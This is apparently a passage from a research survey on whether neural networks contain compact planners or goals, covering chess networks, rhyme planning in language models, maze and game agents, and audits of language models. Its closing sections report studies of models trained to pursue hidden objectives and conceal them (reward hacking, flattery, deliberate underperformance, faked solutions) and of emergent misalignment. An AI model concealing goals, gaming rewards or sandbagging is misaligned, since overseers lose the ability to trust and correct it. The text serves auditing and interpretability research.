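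The result for forgotten puzzles shows that look-ahead is at least partly separate from the preference for safety, since researchers could weaken one while benefiting from the other. Look-ahead is harder to separate from the patterns that suggest which moves to consider.

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly 30⁷, or 22 billion, sequences of seven moves. If patterns narrowed the choice to three moves each time, only 3⁷, or 2,187, sequences would remain. A network with 15 layers could not examine all 22 billion, so Shah's point about the work of proposing plans applies here too.

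Human experts seem to depend on patterns too. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on combining search with a model of human play, cites the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's finding that chess masters calculate little more than weaker players. Later work by Chase and Simon attributed the masters' advantage to seeing which moves are worth considering.

The head that Jenner and colleagues found does not solve this problem, because it carries information about a future move that earlier parts of the network must already have picked out. Features for familiar tactics could help those earlier parts pick out the move. *Chessformer* (2026) reports many such features in another chess network, including features for forks (attacks on two pieces at once) that are most active on the squares involved.

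Leela's external search program is a short procedure that depends on the network in much the same way. It can be separated from the network, but without the network's suggestions it would spend most of its time on bad moves. Researchers have not found such a clean division inside the network. The heads that follow piece movements appear throughout the layers and probably serve simpler purposes as well. None of the experiments removed the network's pattern knowledge to see whether look-ahead still worked. The link that carries information about future moves back to the present one is compact and easy to find, but it could not play chess on its own.

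There is also no known place in the network where someone could substitute a different goal. Jenner thinks a retargetable search is quite unlikely to exist there. He writes that any search in Leela would be specific to chess and might not represent the objective of winning anywhere. His team's results could not show whether the network is trying to win or pursuing something else that usually leads to winning.

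## Language models: planning a rhyme and planning in written text

A language model writing a rhyming poem has a much smaller goal than winning a chess game, because it only has to end the line on a suitable word. In some models, researchers have found a representation of that word before the model starts writing the line, and have replaced it with a representation of another word.

Today's AI agents do most of their planning by writing out their reasoning and reading it back. Much of the plan is then in text that anyone can read, which changes the answer to what is compact.

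### A rhyme chosen in advance

Given a first line that ended in "had to grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written sensible words and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line leading up to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the model's internal workings to find out which it did.

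Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the feed-forward layers using a much larger set of features, as in the study of the newer Leela network. Here the features stand for things such as words and rhyming sounds. With 30 million of them, the researchers traced which features activated which others:

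1. At the end of the first line, features for the sounds "eet", "it" and "et" become active.
2. At the line break, these activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".
3. As the model writes the second line, the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which lead it to write "like".
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features promote the word itself.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead. They could also inject a word that didn't rhyme. In 25 randomly chosen poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Of the positions they tried in the carrot poem, the injection worked only at the line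 break.

This is a small version of what Wentworth hoped for. An internal state at one position determines the target, and when researchers change that state, the model writes different words that lead to the new target. The model also represents the target with a feature it already has, since the "green" feature is active whenever the model reads about something green.

But the target is a single word, and the plan covers one line. The experiment also does not show that the model worked out a line for "rabbit" and another for "habit" and compared them. The paper *Before the Choice* (2026) cites experiments in which models kept information about correct continuations that they did not use, but warns that a model may have this information without having worked out where each option leads.

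Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder misses some of its plans. The method gave them satisfying explanations for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

### How planning grows with model size

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect Claude's weights, so they have looked for similar planning in open-weight models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. A model plans forward if an internal representation of a future word causes it to write that word. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to write words that prepare for that future word. Finding a future word with a probe is not enough to meet either condition. A probe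 could predict the later outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though such a model has no need to plan.

In the simplest test, models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", the model has to anticipate "accountant". Among five Qwen3 models, those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Only the largest, with 14 billion, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

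The 14-billion-parameter model had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article "an". Switching such features off made models worse at choosing "an". When the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models failed, multiplying the features' activity by five often corrected the error. Those models seem to have an early version of the mechanism that they don't use reliably. In a similar test, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

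Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme and strengthened those for another. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the intervention did not make the words before the rhyme fit it any better. With the new rhyme's features still active, the model was just as likely to produce that rhyme after the original wording of the second line as after the altered wording.

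The traced circuits suggest that the model starts the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, features that detect the end of a line of verse cause the model to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line. In a few circuits, the 14-billion-parameter model did plan a short phrase, with a feature for "night" active before it wrote "in the night".

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have used up easier ways to improve their predictions. During ordinary training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before predicting the next word, so the mistake doesn't carry over into later predictions. Reinforcement learning, in which models continue from their own words, may encourage planning more.

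### Where the rhyme is stored

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged a model's activations at the end of many lines with each rhyme and computed

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" − average for "-ing")

They added this vector to the activations at one position. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

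Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models. To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked each model to complete the second line. The models, including the smallest, supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. The researchers concluded that this kind of planning is universal.

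Maar and colleagues' results can be reconciled with Hanna and Ameisen's seemingly conflicting couplet results if most open models prepare a rhyme shortly before writing it. A plan made one or two words before the rhyme could pass Maar and colleagues' test. For example, "light" is an easy guess after "bathed in a golden", whatever the model was doing at the start of the line. In Gemma 2, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets, and they usually mattered only towards the end of the line.

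Steering at the last word of the first line changes the model's information about that line, which would alter the rhyme even if the model had not planned ahead. An effect from steering at the line break is better evidence that a plan already exists, but Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in two sizes of Gemma.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, confirmed this by patching in activations from a poem with a different rhyme. The table gives the share of second lines that took on the other poem's rhyme when they replaced the activations in all layers at one position:

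| Position replaced | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of the first line | 85% | 76% | 75% |
| Line break | 67% | 1% | 2% |

Probes could predict the coming rhyme at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma-3-27B used the information from that position to produce the rhyme. The other two used information from the earlier rhyming word instead. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model.

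In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the rhyming word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. When they replaced only the information these heads carried from the rhyming word, the rhyme changed in 57% of lines, while the same test on random sets of heads had no effect. The 57% is close to the 63% they got by replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer. Both percentages are uncertain because the test used only five pairs of poems.

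These links are compact and can be located. They carry a rhyme that other parts of the network have to turn into a sensible line, much as the attention head in Leela carries a move that other parts have to find. They also seem specific to rhyming. When Maar and colleagues tested questions whose answers required "a" or "an", the heads that carried rhymes contributed little. Hanna and Ameisen describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal, with no unified mechanism. If each kind of task has its own small planner, the whole collection could be hard to describe even if each planner is easy to describe.

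### Telling planning from improvisation

A single model can both plan and improvise. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count a model as planning if it has a feature for a word it has not yet written, and if suppressing that feature early removes the word and changes the words leading up to it. If suppression works only immediately before the word, they count the model as improvising.

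Given the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The rhyme was good, but the features for "habit" had no effect until the last moment. On 60 short programming tasks that the model solved, the method identified planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive on the rest.

One of the planned programs used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Features for the "2" were active before the model opened the first bracket. When the researchers suppressed them, the model dropped the formula and wrote a program that called itself repeatedly and failed the tests. These features therefore influenced the model's choice of method as well as a later character in the program. Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for when the model planned, and the model sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one word to the next.

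*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) initially reported that two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, had a planning site like Claude's. In one test, Jacopin suppressed features for words ending in "-out" and activated a feature for "around". At one position this raised the probability of "around" to 46%, but at all the others the probability stayed below one in a million.

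That position was the last in the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin wrote that the line break has no causal effect in these models. The original result is weak evidence of planning, because a model can respond to a feature for the next word without planning.

Six other methods, including steering vectors and replacing all the activations at a position, failed to produce the intended rhyming word. The same kind of steering did change the model's answer to a factual question from Paris to Berlin. Jacopin first concluded that only transcoder features could reveal planning, but the correction limits this conclusion to the six methods he tried. Meanwhile, Maar and colleagues had succeeded with steering vectors applied at the end of the preceding line.

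Jacopin also compared the attention heads involved in rhyming and in recalling facts. In Llama 3.2 1B, five heads responded to changes in the planned rhyme on at least two of four prompts, and none was among the ten heads most involved in recalling facts. This doesn't show that planning and knowledge are separate, because chance would usually produce the same result. Five heads chosen at random from the model's 512 would share an average of only 0.1 heads with any given ten. On one of the four prompts, the head that responded most to the change in rhyme was also the head most involved in recalling facts.

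### Search in a single pass

Rhyming needs little search, since a model can pick a familiar rhyme and write towards it. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) studied a task that cannot be solved reliably without search. They trained small transformers to take a list of points joined by one-way arrows, with a start and a goal, and name the next point on a route to the goal. This is equivalent to finding a simple proof in which each arrow is a statement such as "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur".

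Networks trained on random graphs did badly on long routes because the goal in most of those graphs was only one or two steps away. The researchers then generated graphs with an even mix of distances and no useful shortcuts. A six-layer network learned to solve these almost perfectly.

Its method is easy to describe. Each point keeps a set of the points it can reach. If point 1 can reach point 3, and point 3 can reach point 5, the next layer adds point 5 to the set for point 1. The network does this for all points at once. Each layer can join two routes of equal length, so the distance covered can double every time:

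1, 2, 4, 8, …, 2^L steps after L layers

Six layers could in principle cover 64 steps, but the learned version often joined shorter routes than it could have. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also handle searches of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones.

Training produced this compact search without anyone programming it. The search is also retargetable, because the goal is part of the input and the same weights work for any goal. But it needs the whole map in the prompt, with a place to store the reachable set for every point. Neither a chess player nor an agent planning a week's work can list every possible state this way.

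Training also became less reliable as the graphs grew. With eight layers, the share of successful training runs fell towards zero. On graphs with up to 31 points, larger networks did not consistently need less training to learn the method.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, offer a partial explanation. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide whether two points in a graph are connected if no route needs more than 3^L steps. When most training examples are within this limit, the network learns the general algorithm. Examples beyond it push the network towards a heuristic based on how many connections each point has. In experiments, ordinary transformers also learned the exact algorithm once the researchers removed the examples that were too hard. If the same is true of language, ordinary training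 may favour heuristics even where a short algorithm exists, because internet text contains many problems that need more steps than a model can perform in one pass.

### Language models as lookup tables

Some people conclude that language models mostly look things up. According to *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. The theory is hard to test without a measure of similarity, and it doesn't explain how a model does a task. A related view, close to the heuristics hypothesis, is that the network selects from a huge collection of shallow circuits by matching them to its input.

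Lindsey and colleagues found something like this when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated a sum near 92, and another retrieved the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. Haiku's arithmetic therefore mixes memory with calculation, the two explanations that Merullo and colleagues could not tell apart in their model.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active when the model had to predict the end time of an observation in a table of astronomical measurements, and when it had to work out the year of a journal's 36th volume in a scientific citation. So a lookup table can be compact if the model reuses it, because there are only 100 pairs of single digits to add, however many kinds of text they appear in. Nobody has measured how often large language models reuse their other circuits in this way.

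### Planning in written text

A model that writes out its reasoning can take more steps in sequence than fit into one pass through its layers. Each word it writes goes back in at the first layer, so the number of steps can grow with the number of words. Saparov and colleagues cite a proof that transformers can in theory carry out any computation this way, but the proof does not show that training will teach them to.

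They also trained small networks to write out a depth-first search, which follows one route until it gets stuck and then goes back to try another. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tested, but the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and larger networks needed more total computation to learn it. These networks learned from scratch by copying correct searches, so the result is weaker evidence about models such as VibeThinker-3B, which did not start from scratch.

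Several parts of written planning are compact. The rule for depth-first search fits in a sentence. A 500-token plan from Qwen3 takes up at most about a kilobyte, because each token comes from a vocabulary of 151,936 and so carries at most log₂(151,936), or about 17, bits. The goal is usually in the text too, and a user can change it by asking for something else.

The part that chooses each step is much larger. When an agent writes that it will check a log file before changing any code, that choice may depend on anything it has learned about software. Leela's external search depends on its network in the same way. A reader can see from the text which options the agent considered, but not why it thought of those and missed others.

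The text can also misrepresent what happens inside the network. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but its features had not followed those steps. Maar and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. In those cases, the models must have favoured the answer before they wrote the argument, just as Haiku had chosen "rabbit" before it wrote the line.

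Attention also lets a model carry information forward without writing it down, since later words can draw on the activations of earlier ones. Haiku's plan for "rabbit" affected the whole line before the word appeared. But when a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, the model has to write some intermediate results in the text. Written plans should therefore be most informative on long and difficult tasks, though even then the model could leave out its reasons.

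### A switch and a mechanism

A small change can have a large effect on what a model does, but the size of the change doesn't measure the size of the skill. A steering vector for Gemma-3-27B can make the model write a line with a different rhyme. The vector contains 5,376 numbers, which take up about 11 kilobytes at 16 bits each, roughly a quarter of the size of Crafty's search file. It triggers or redirects a skill, but contains no English words or rules for building a sentence. The mechanism that performs the skill is in the network's 27 billion parameters.

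The same reasoning applies to training. Suppose reinforcement learning turned a model with 3 billion parameters into a good reasoner by changing only 10,000 of them. Recording the new values at 16 bits each would take 20 kilobytes, and recording which parameters changed would take another 40. Those 60 kilobytes would describe only the difference between the two models. If the original model could already reason but seldom did, the mechanism for reasoning would be in the parameters that stayed the same, and its description could be any length.

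One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the model had the skill before the change. Nainani and colleagues compared the instruction-trained Gemma-2-2B with its base version. The base version solved all 11 tasks on which the later model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the later model planned. On the formula task, the base version planned for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong answer. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the base version wrote the correct formula. In this case, further training had mainly helped the model choose between plans it could already make.

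On another task, the later model planned to sort a list of digits, while the base version aimed for the largest digit and never sorted the list. The researchers found no competing correct plan in the base version, so a simple switch would have had none to select.

*Internalizing the Future* (2026) reports a case where the switch was much easier to train than the mechanism. Training agents to write in a look-ahead format taught them to imitate the structure of foresight, but not to predict reliably what would happen. The paper therefore adds a stage of training on many records of agents at work, with summaries of what happened later, before the format training and reinforcement learning.

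A developer who found a switch for planning could use it to detect when a model plans, or to make it plan more or less often. The planner it controls could be either a short search procedure or thousands of heuristics, and the developer would have to examine the rest of the network to find out which.

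## Small game agents: looking for a goal and changing it

Agents in simple games allow a harder test than replacing a planned rhyme, which changes one line of a poem. An agent has to take many steps to reach a goal, and researchers can watch whether it gets there.

When an edit redirects an agent, it may have changed any of three things:

- a target location, so that the agent goes after the same thing in a different place
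- a choice among trained behaviours, so that the agent does something else it had already learned to do
- the aim of a general planner, so that the agent works out how to achieve something new

Wentworth proposed retargeting the search, which means changing a planner's goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes planning as working out a policy from a goal and a model of the environment. If an agent plans this way, giving it a new goal should produce a new policy without further training.

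### The maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) also found a bias towards that corner in a maze network.

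In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances. One of these, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, seemed to matter even after they allowed for the number of steps. A planner looking for the shortest route would ignore straight-line distance, so the network seems to go to the cheese partly because it looks close.

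About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels are most active at the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels also carry other information.

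They then set a single activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a high value at a position of their choice. The agent often went there, in some mazes ignoring the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

where each p is the probability of the correct move on the direct route to the chosen square and n is the number of moves. On 13×13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647. A weaker edit in all 11 channels raised it to 0.695.

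These figures are averages per step, and the agent reaches its target much less often than they might suggest. If each move were correct with probability 0.647, the agent would make ten correct moves in a row only about 1.3% of the time, although it could also arrive after a detour. Results also varied widely between squares. The edit worked well near the agent's usual route to the top right and became less reliable further away. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also track its location.

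The edit changed a target location. It had much the same effect as moving the cheese, and the network's learned response to cheese stayed the same. Another experiment supports this reading. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, the agent mostly ignored the cheese, often behaving as if someone had hidden it. This difference vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. If the vector had represented how strongly the agent pursues cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was.

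### Keys, locks and a gem

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, by a master's student at the University of Cape Town, extended this work to a game with several targets. The agent has to collect up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) to open locks and reach a gem. The same channels in the network responded to all four targets (the three keys and the gem), but at different levels, and no target had separate channels of its own.

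In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first 93% of the time. When the student added 4.8 to every activation in a late layer, it collected the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. There was no obvious way to predict which number would lead to which target. In an earlier layer, for example, adding 0.3 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time.

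Adding a number to the activations may work because it imitates a later stage of the game. The activations are strongly negative in areas the agent still has to visit and rise towards zero as it collects each item, so raising all of them makes it look as if the blue key is gone and the green one comes next. This doesn't explain why lowering them leads the agent to the red key. The edits also pushed activations outside their normal range, so they may not work through the mechanism the network normally uses to choose a target.

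Setting activations to zero, which is within their normal range, gave a clearer result. When the student did this in three arms of the maze, the agent always went to the remaining arm. But when the items changed places, the agent still avoided the same three arms. So this edit controls where the agent goes, while the added number selects among the items the agent had learned to collect.

### Steering without finding a goal

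An edit can redirect an agent even when nobody has found a goal inside it. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small network to cross a grid that had an upper and a lower route to the same destination. Without steering, the network took the upper route 43% of the time. Three existing steering methods, which compare activations from runs along each route, left this figure between 41% and 49%.

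The comparison fails because the network has no memory. At the square where the routes divide, it receives the same input and has the same activations whichever way the agent is about to go, so the difference in activations is zero. The activations differ only after the agent has chosen a route.

Poupart and colleagues instead calculated a vector

v = average of (G − b) · ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

where G is the reward that followed an action a, b is a typical reward for comparison, and the last term is the change in the activations h that would make the action more likely when the agent observes o. Adding a multiple of v makes well-rewarded actions more likely. With a reward for the upper route, the agent took it 82% of the time.

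The method needs only the agent's actions and their rewards, so its success is not evidence that the agent represents a goal. The agent could already follow both routes, and the vector changed how often it chose each one.

Consistent preferences don't prove that an agent has a separate goal either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some of them in two stages with different objects. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, many of which were new to them. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. An agent's preferences can therefore be described briefly, but the network could still produce them through separate responses to shapes and colours.

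Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage often survived the second. Retraining a system to correct its goal may therefore leave part of the old goal in place.

### Bush's search for goals

Thomas Bush, first author on the Sokoban probe study, looked for a more general kind of goal in *Searching for Goals*, which he also posted as *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*. He trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Many tasks depend on others. For example, mining iron requires a stone pickaxe. Bush chose the game because he thought these dependencies might encourage an agent to reason about distant goals and reuse skills across them.

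Bush trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the game's description of the situation. Using the probes' directions as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals. Bush concluded that the agent does not seem to represent explicit goals.

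The comparison between probes is weak evidence for this. If the situation usually determines what the agent should do next, a probe on the situation will do well whether or not the agent represents a goal. A linear probe can also miss information that is stored nonlinearly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used nonlinear probes to recover the rough position of the goal from a language model moving around a grid. The failure of steering in Craftax is more informative, although the steering directions also came only from linear probes.

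Bush had more success with the weights:

1. He trained the agent for another 50 million steps with a reward for only one thing, such as killing cows, gathering coal or making torches. He penalised changes to the weights, to keep them small.
2. He found the weights that had changed most.
3. He copied only those into the original agent.

Copying 500 to 50,000 of the retrained agent's 5 million weights into the original agent was enough to make it perform as well on the new reward as the retrained one. When Bush repeated the extra training in different game worlds, many of the same weights changed. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped with those for hunting skeletons, as expected for similar tasks. When he copied the weights for two goals at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

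So small sets of weights can control which tasks the agent pursues. These weights might evaluate actions according to different goals, but Bush thinks they more likely strengthen immediate responses, such as mining coal when it is nearby. Overall, he interprets the agent as having partly retargetable reflexes for particular goals, but no retargetable reasoning about distant ones. He calls the evidence from the weights inconclusive.

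The copied weights were also useful only because Bush had already trained an agent on each new reward. He did not find a place where he could write in a goal of his choice. Most of the rewards were for repeating things the agent had learned to do in ordinary play, so the results are consistent with the edits selecting among trained behaviours.

### Comparing weights before and after retraining

*Trying to isolate objectives* describes an earlier attempt to find an agent's goal through changes in its weights. Its author trained an agent on one reward until it should have known its environment well, then trained it on a different reward. Since the agent would have little left to learn about the environment, the author hoped that most of the weight changes during the second round of training would be to its objective.

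This would work only if the agent used its objective and knowledge to decide what to do as it went along. If training had instead built the behaviour into the weights, the second reward would change those weights too, and the author thinks this is what happened.

The author also subtracted the change from the original agent, hoping it would then avoid whatever the second reward encouraged. After some retraining to repair the damage to its abilities, the agent showed no sign of doing so. The author later realized that the test assumed reversing a change in the weights would reverse the objective, which need not be true.

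The author reports other mistakes, including not thinking early enough about how to choose two largely unrelated rewards. A more basic mistake was starting the experiments without working out what an "objective" inside a network would be. The post's section on this question, written weeks later, considers two possibilities that the experiments had overlooked. An agent might store only a pointer to something in its environment, or it might have no explicit objective, only many heuristics that different situations activate.

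Bush showed that a small part of the change in the weights is enough to transfer a behaviour. But the change could still consist of heuristics, so his experiments don't restore support for the original idea.

Another researcher tried to make a separate goal easier to find by repeatedly switching an agent's training between picking up a blue key and picking up a purple one. After an initial period of learning, the agent scored well at the end of nearly every phase, even though each phase was too short to learn the task from nothing, so some of what it had learned must have served both tasks. The agent could have a planner with a replaceable goal, or it could have a shared ability to walk to a key and avoid the moving obstacle, with a separate response to each colour. The researcher hoped to distinguish these possibilities by editing the agent to collect a yellow key, which it had never had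 a reason to prefer.

### What would show a retargetable planner

A yellow key would be a good start, but an agent that can walk to any object might need only a new target. A convincing test needs a goal that requires a new sequence of steps. In Craftax, researchers could choose a structure that the agent had never built and that needed several materials. They would then have to:

1. find the goal representation using other goals, without training the agent on the new one
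2. change only that representation
3. check that the agent gathers the right materials in a workable order, and finds another way if they block its usual source

If the agent succeeded, and random edits of the same size did not make it succeed, the best explanation would be that it had worked out a plan for the new goal. If it walked to the building site without the materials, the edit would have changed only a target location. If it started gathering coal because it had often done so in training, the edit would have triggered an old behaviour.

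None of the agents above has passed a test like this. In the Sokoban experiments, Bush and colleagues changed the route to the boxes, but the agent was still trying to put them on the targets. Bush considers retargeting infeasible in that game.

These results are only weak evidence against retargetable planners in general, because most of the agents had little use for a replaceable goal. The maze agent always looked for cheese, and the key-collecting agent always needed the keys in the same order. Craftax is a fairer test because it has many tasks that depend on one another, but it still rewarded the agent from one fixed list. A commenter on *Trying to isolate objectives* suggested games that require search and have changeable objectives, such as chess with varying rules. An agent trained on these would benefit from keeping its goal separate from its planning.

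Bush suggests that advanced agents built on language models may not need such a general planner to be retargetable in practice. Their training data covers so many subjects that they may already have learned goals about anything developers would want to choose.

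## Language models: hidden objectives and general character

The prompt usually contains the goal of a language model's task, but safety researchers worry more about objectives and traits that aren't in the prompt. A model could have learned a hidden objective in training, or it could have a general character, such as recklessness or malice, that affects how it handles every request. If either were a single representation in one part of the network, developers could look for it.

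### A contest to find a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). The objective was a form of reward hacking, or getting high scores in training without doing what the developers want. The researchers trained the model on synthetic documents, written by a language model to resemble ordinary training data, and also trained it to conceal its objective.

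*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. In a summary of his 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Robert Wiblin writes that the winning teams had sparse autoencoders. These break a model's activations down into features, much like the transcoder that revealed Claude's plan to rhyme with "rabbit".

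There was also a sign that the model had learned something fairly unified. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mention in *Teaching Claude Why* that in this kind of training, once a model has been trained on documents describing a whole character, further training on some of the character's traits brings out the others too.

The contest is encouraging for interpretability, but it doesn't show that the teams needed to look inside the network. The same study introduced a method that uses only the model's output, in which auditors make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. That message may include information the model has learned to leave out of its replies. The contest also tested only one model, and people who already know the answer can't take part in a repeat.

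### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start again without remembering the answer. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They taught each version its behaviour through either documents describing it or example conversations, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

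The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end. The table shows how often one of the guesses was right:

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many automatic continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat and many automatic user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and many replies with a forced opening | 51.6% |
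| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the network's internals. In each, another language model writes a wide range of prompts and the agent reads the results. Changing the activations to steer models towards honesty did harm because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that use a model's activations. The tools raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. Those models had learned their behaviour from documents, and had learned to avoid confessing it by imitating evasive replies. The tools made almost no difference when the behaviour came from example conversations. When the training also penalised confessions, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with the tools than with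 chat alone.

In one case, internal features helped the agent discover that a model was biased against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in only 1 of 16 attempts using chat. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about specific laws, and succeeded in 8 attempts. But it succeeded in 15 using automatic continuations of raw text.

Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. None of the internal tools exposed this. But when the agent had the model write user messages, the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic, so the agent checked how the model treated people from other companies. A trace of the training data revealed the behaviour, without anyone needing to find an objective inside the network.

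These results suggest that a hidden behaviour can be hard to read even when it has a specific location in the model. The researchers added each behaviour through an adapter, a limited set of changes to the model's weights, so its origin was about as localised as it could be. None of the internal tools compared the model with its original version, however, although such comparisons can be powerful. Sheshadri and colleagues cite experiments in which an agent that compared activations before and after narrow training identified its subject much better than agents that could only ask questions. They also warn that harmful behaviour that develops gradually across a model's whole training may be harder to find than planted behaviour.

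Output alone is not always enough either. In another cited contest, auditors who could only observe behaviour failed to identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

### Emergent misalignment

A second line of research began in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model had learned something from the code's apparent intent.

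Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They found that incorrect advice on health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as insecure code. A model trained on bad car advice, for example, suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

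1. They recorded the features' activity on 44 test prompts, before and after the harmful training.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.
3. They added each of these to the original model's activations, to see whether it caused misalignment.
4. They kept the ten with the strongest effect, and checked that subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

Wang and colleagues called the strongest feature the "toxic persona" feature. It was most active on speech by morally dubious characters and on prompts that ask a model to play a character without rules. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others they examined. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the models still scored zero for misalignment. Visible misalignment required 25% bad examples for health advice and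 75% for code.

Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training data, including bad ones. Strengthening a bad character makes bad advice more likely, which improves the model's score on the new training examples. But it also brings out the character's other habits, which appear everywhere.

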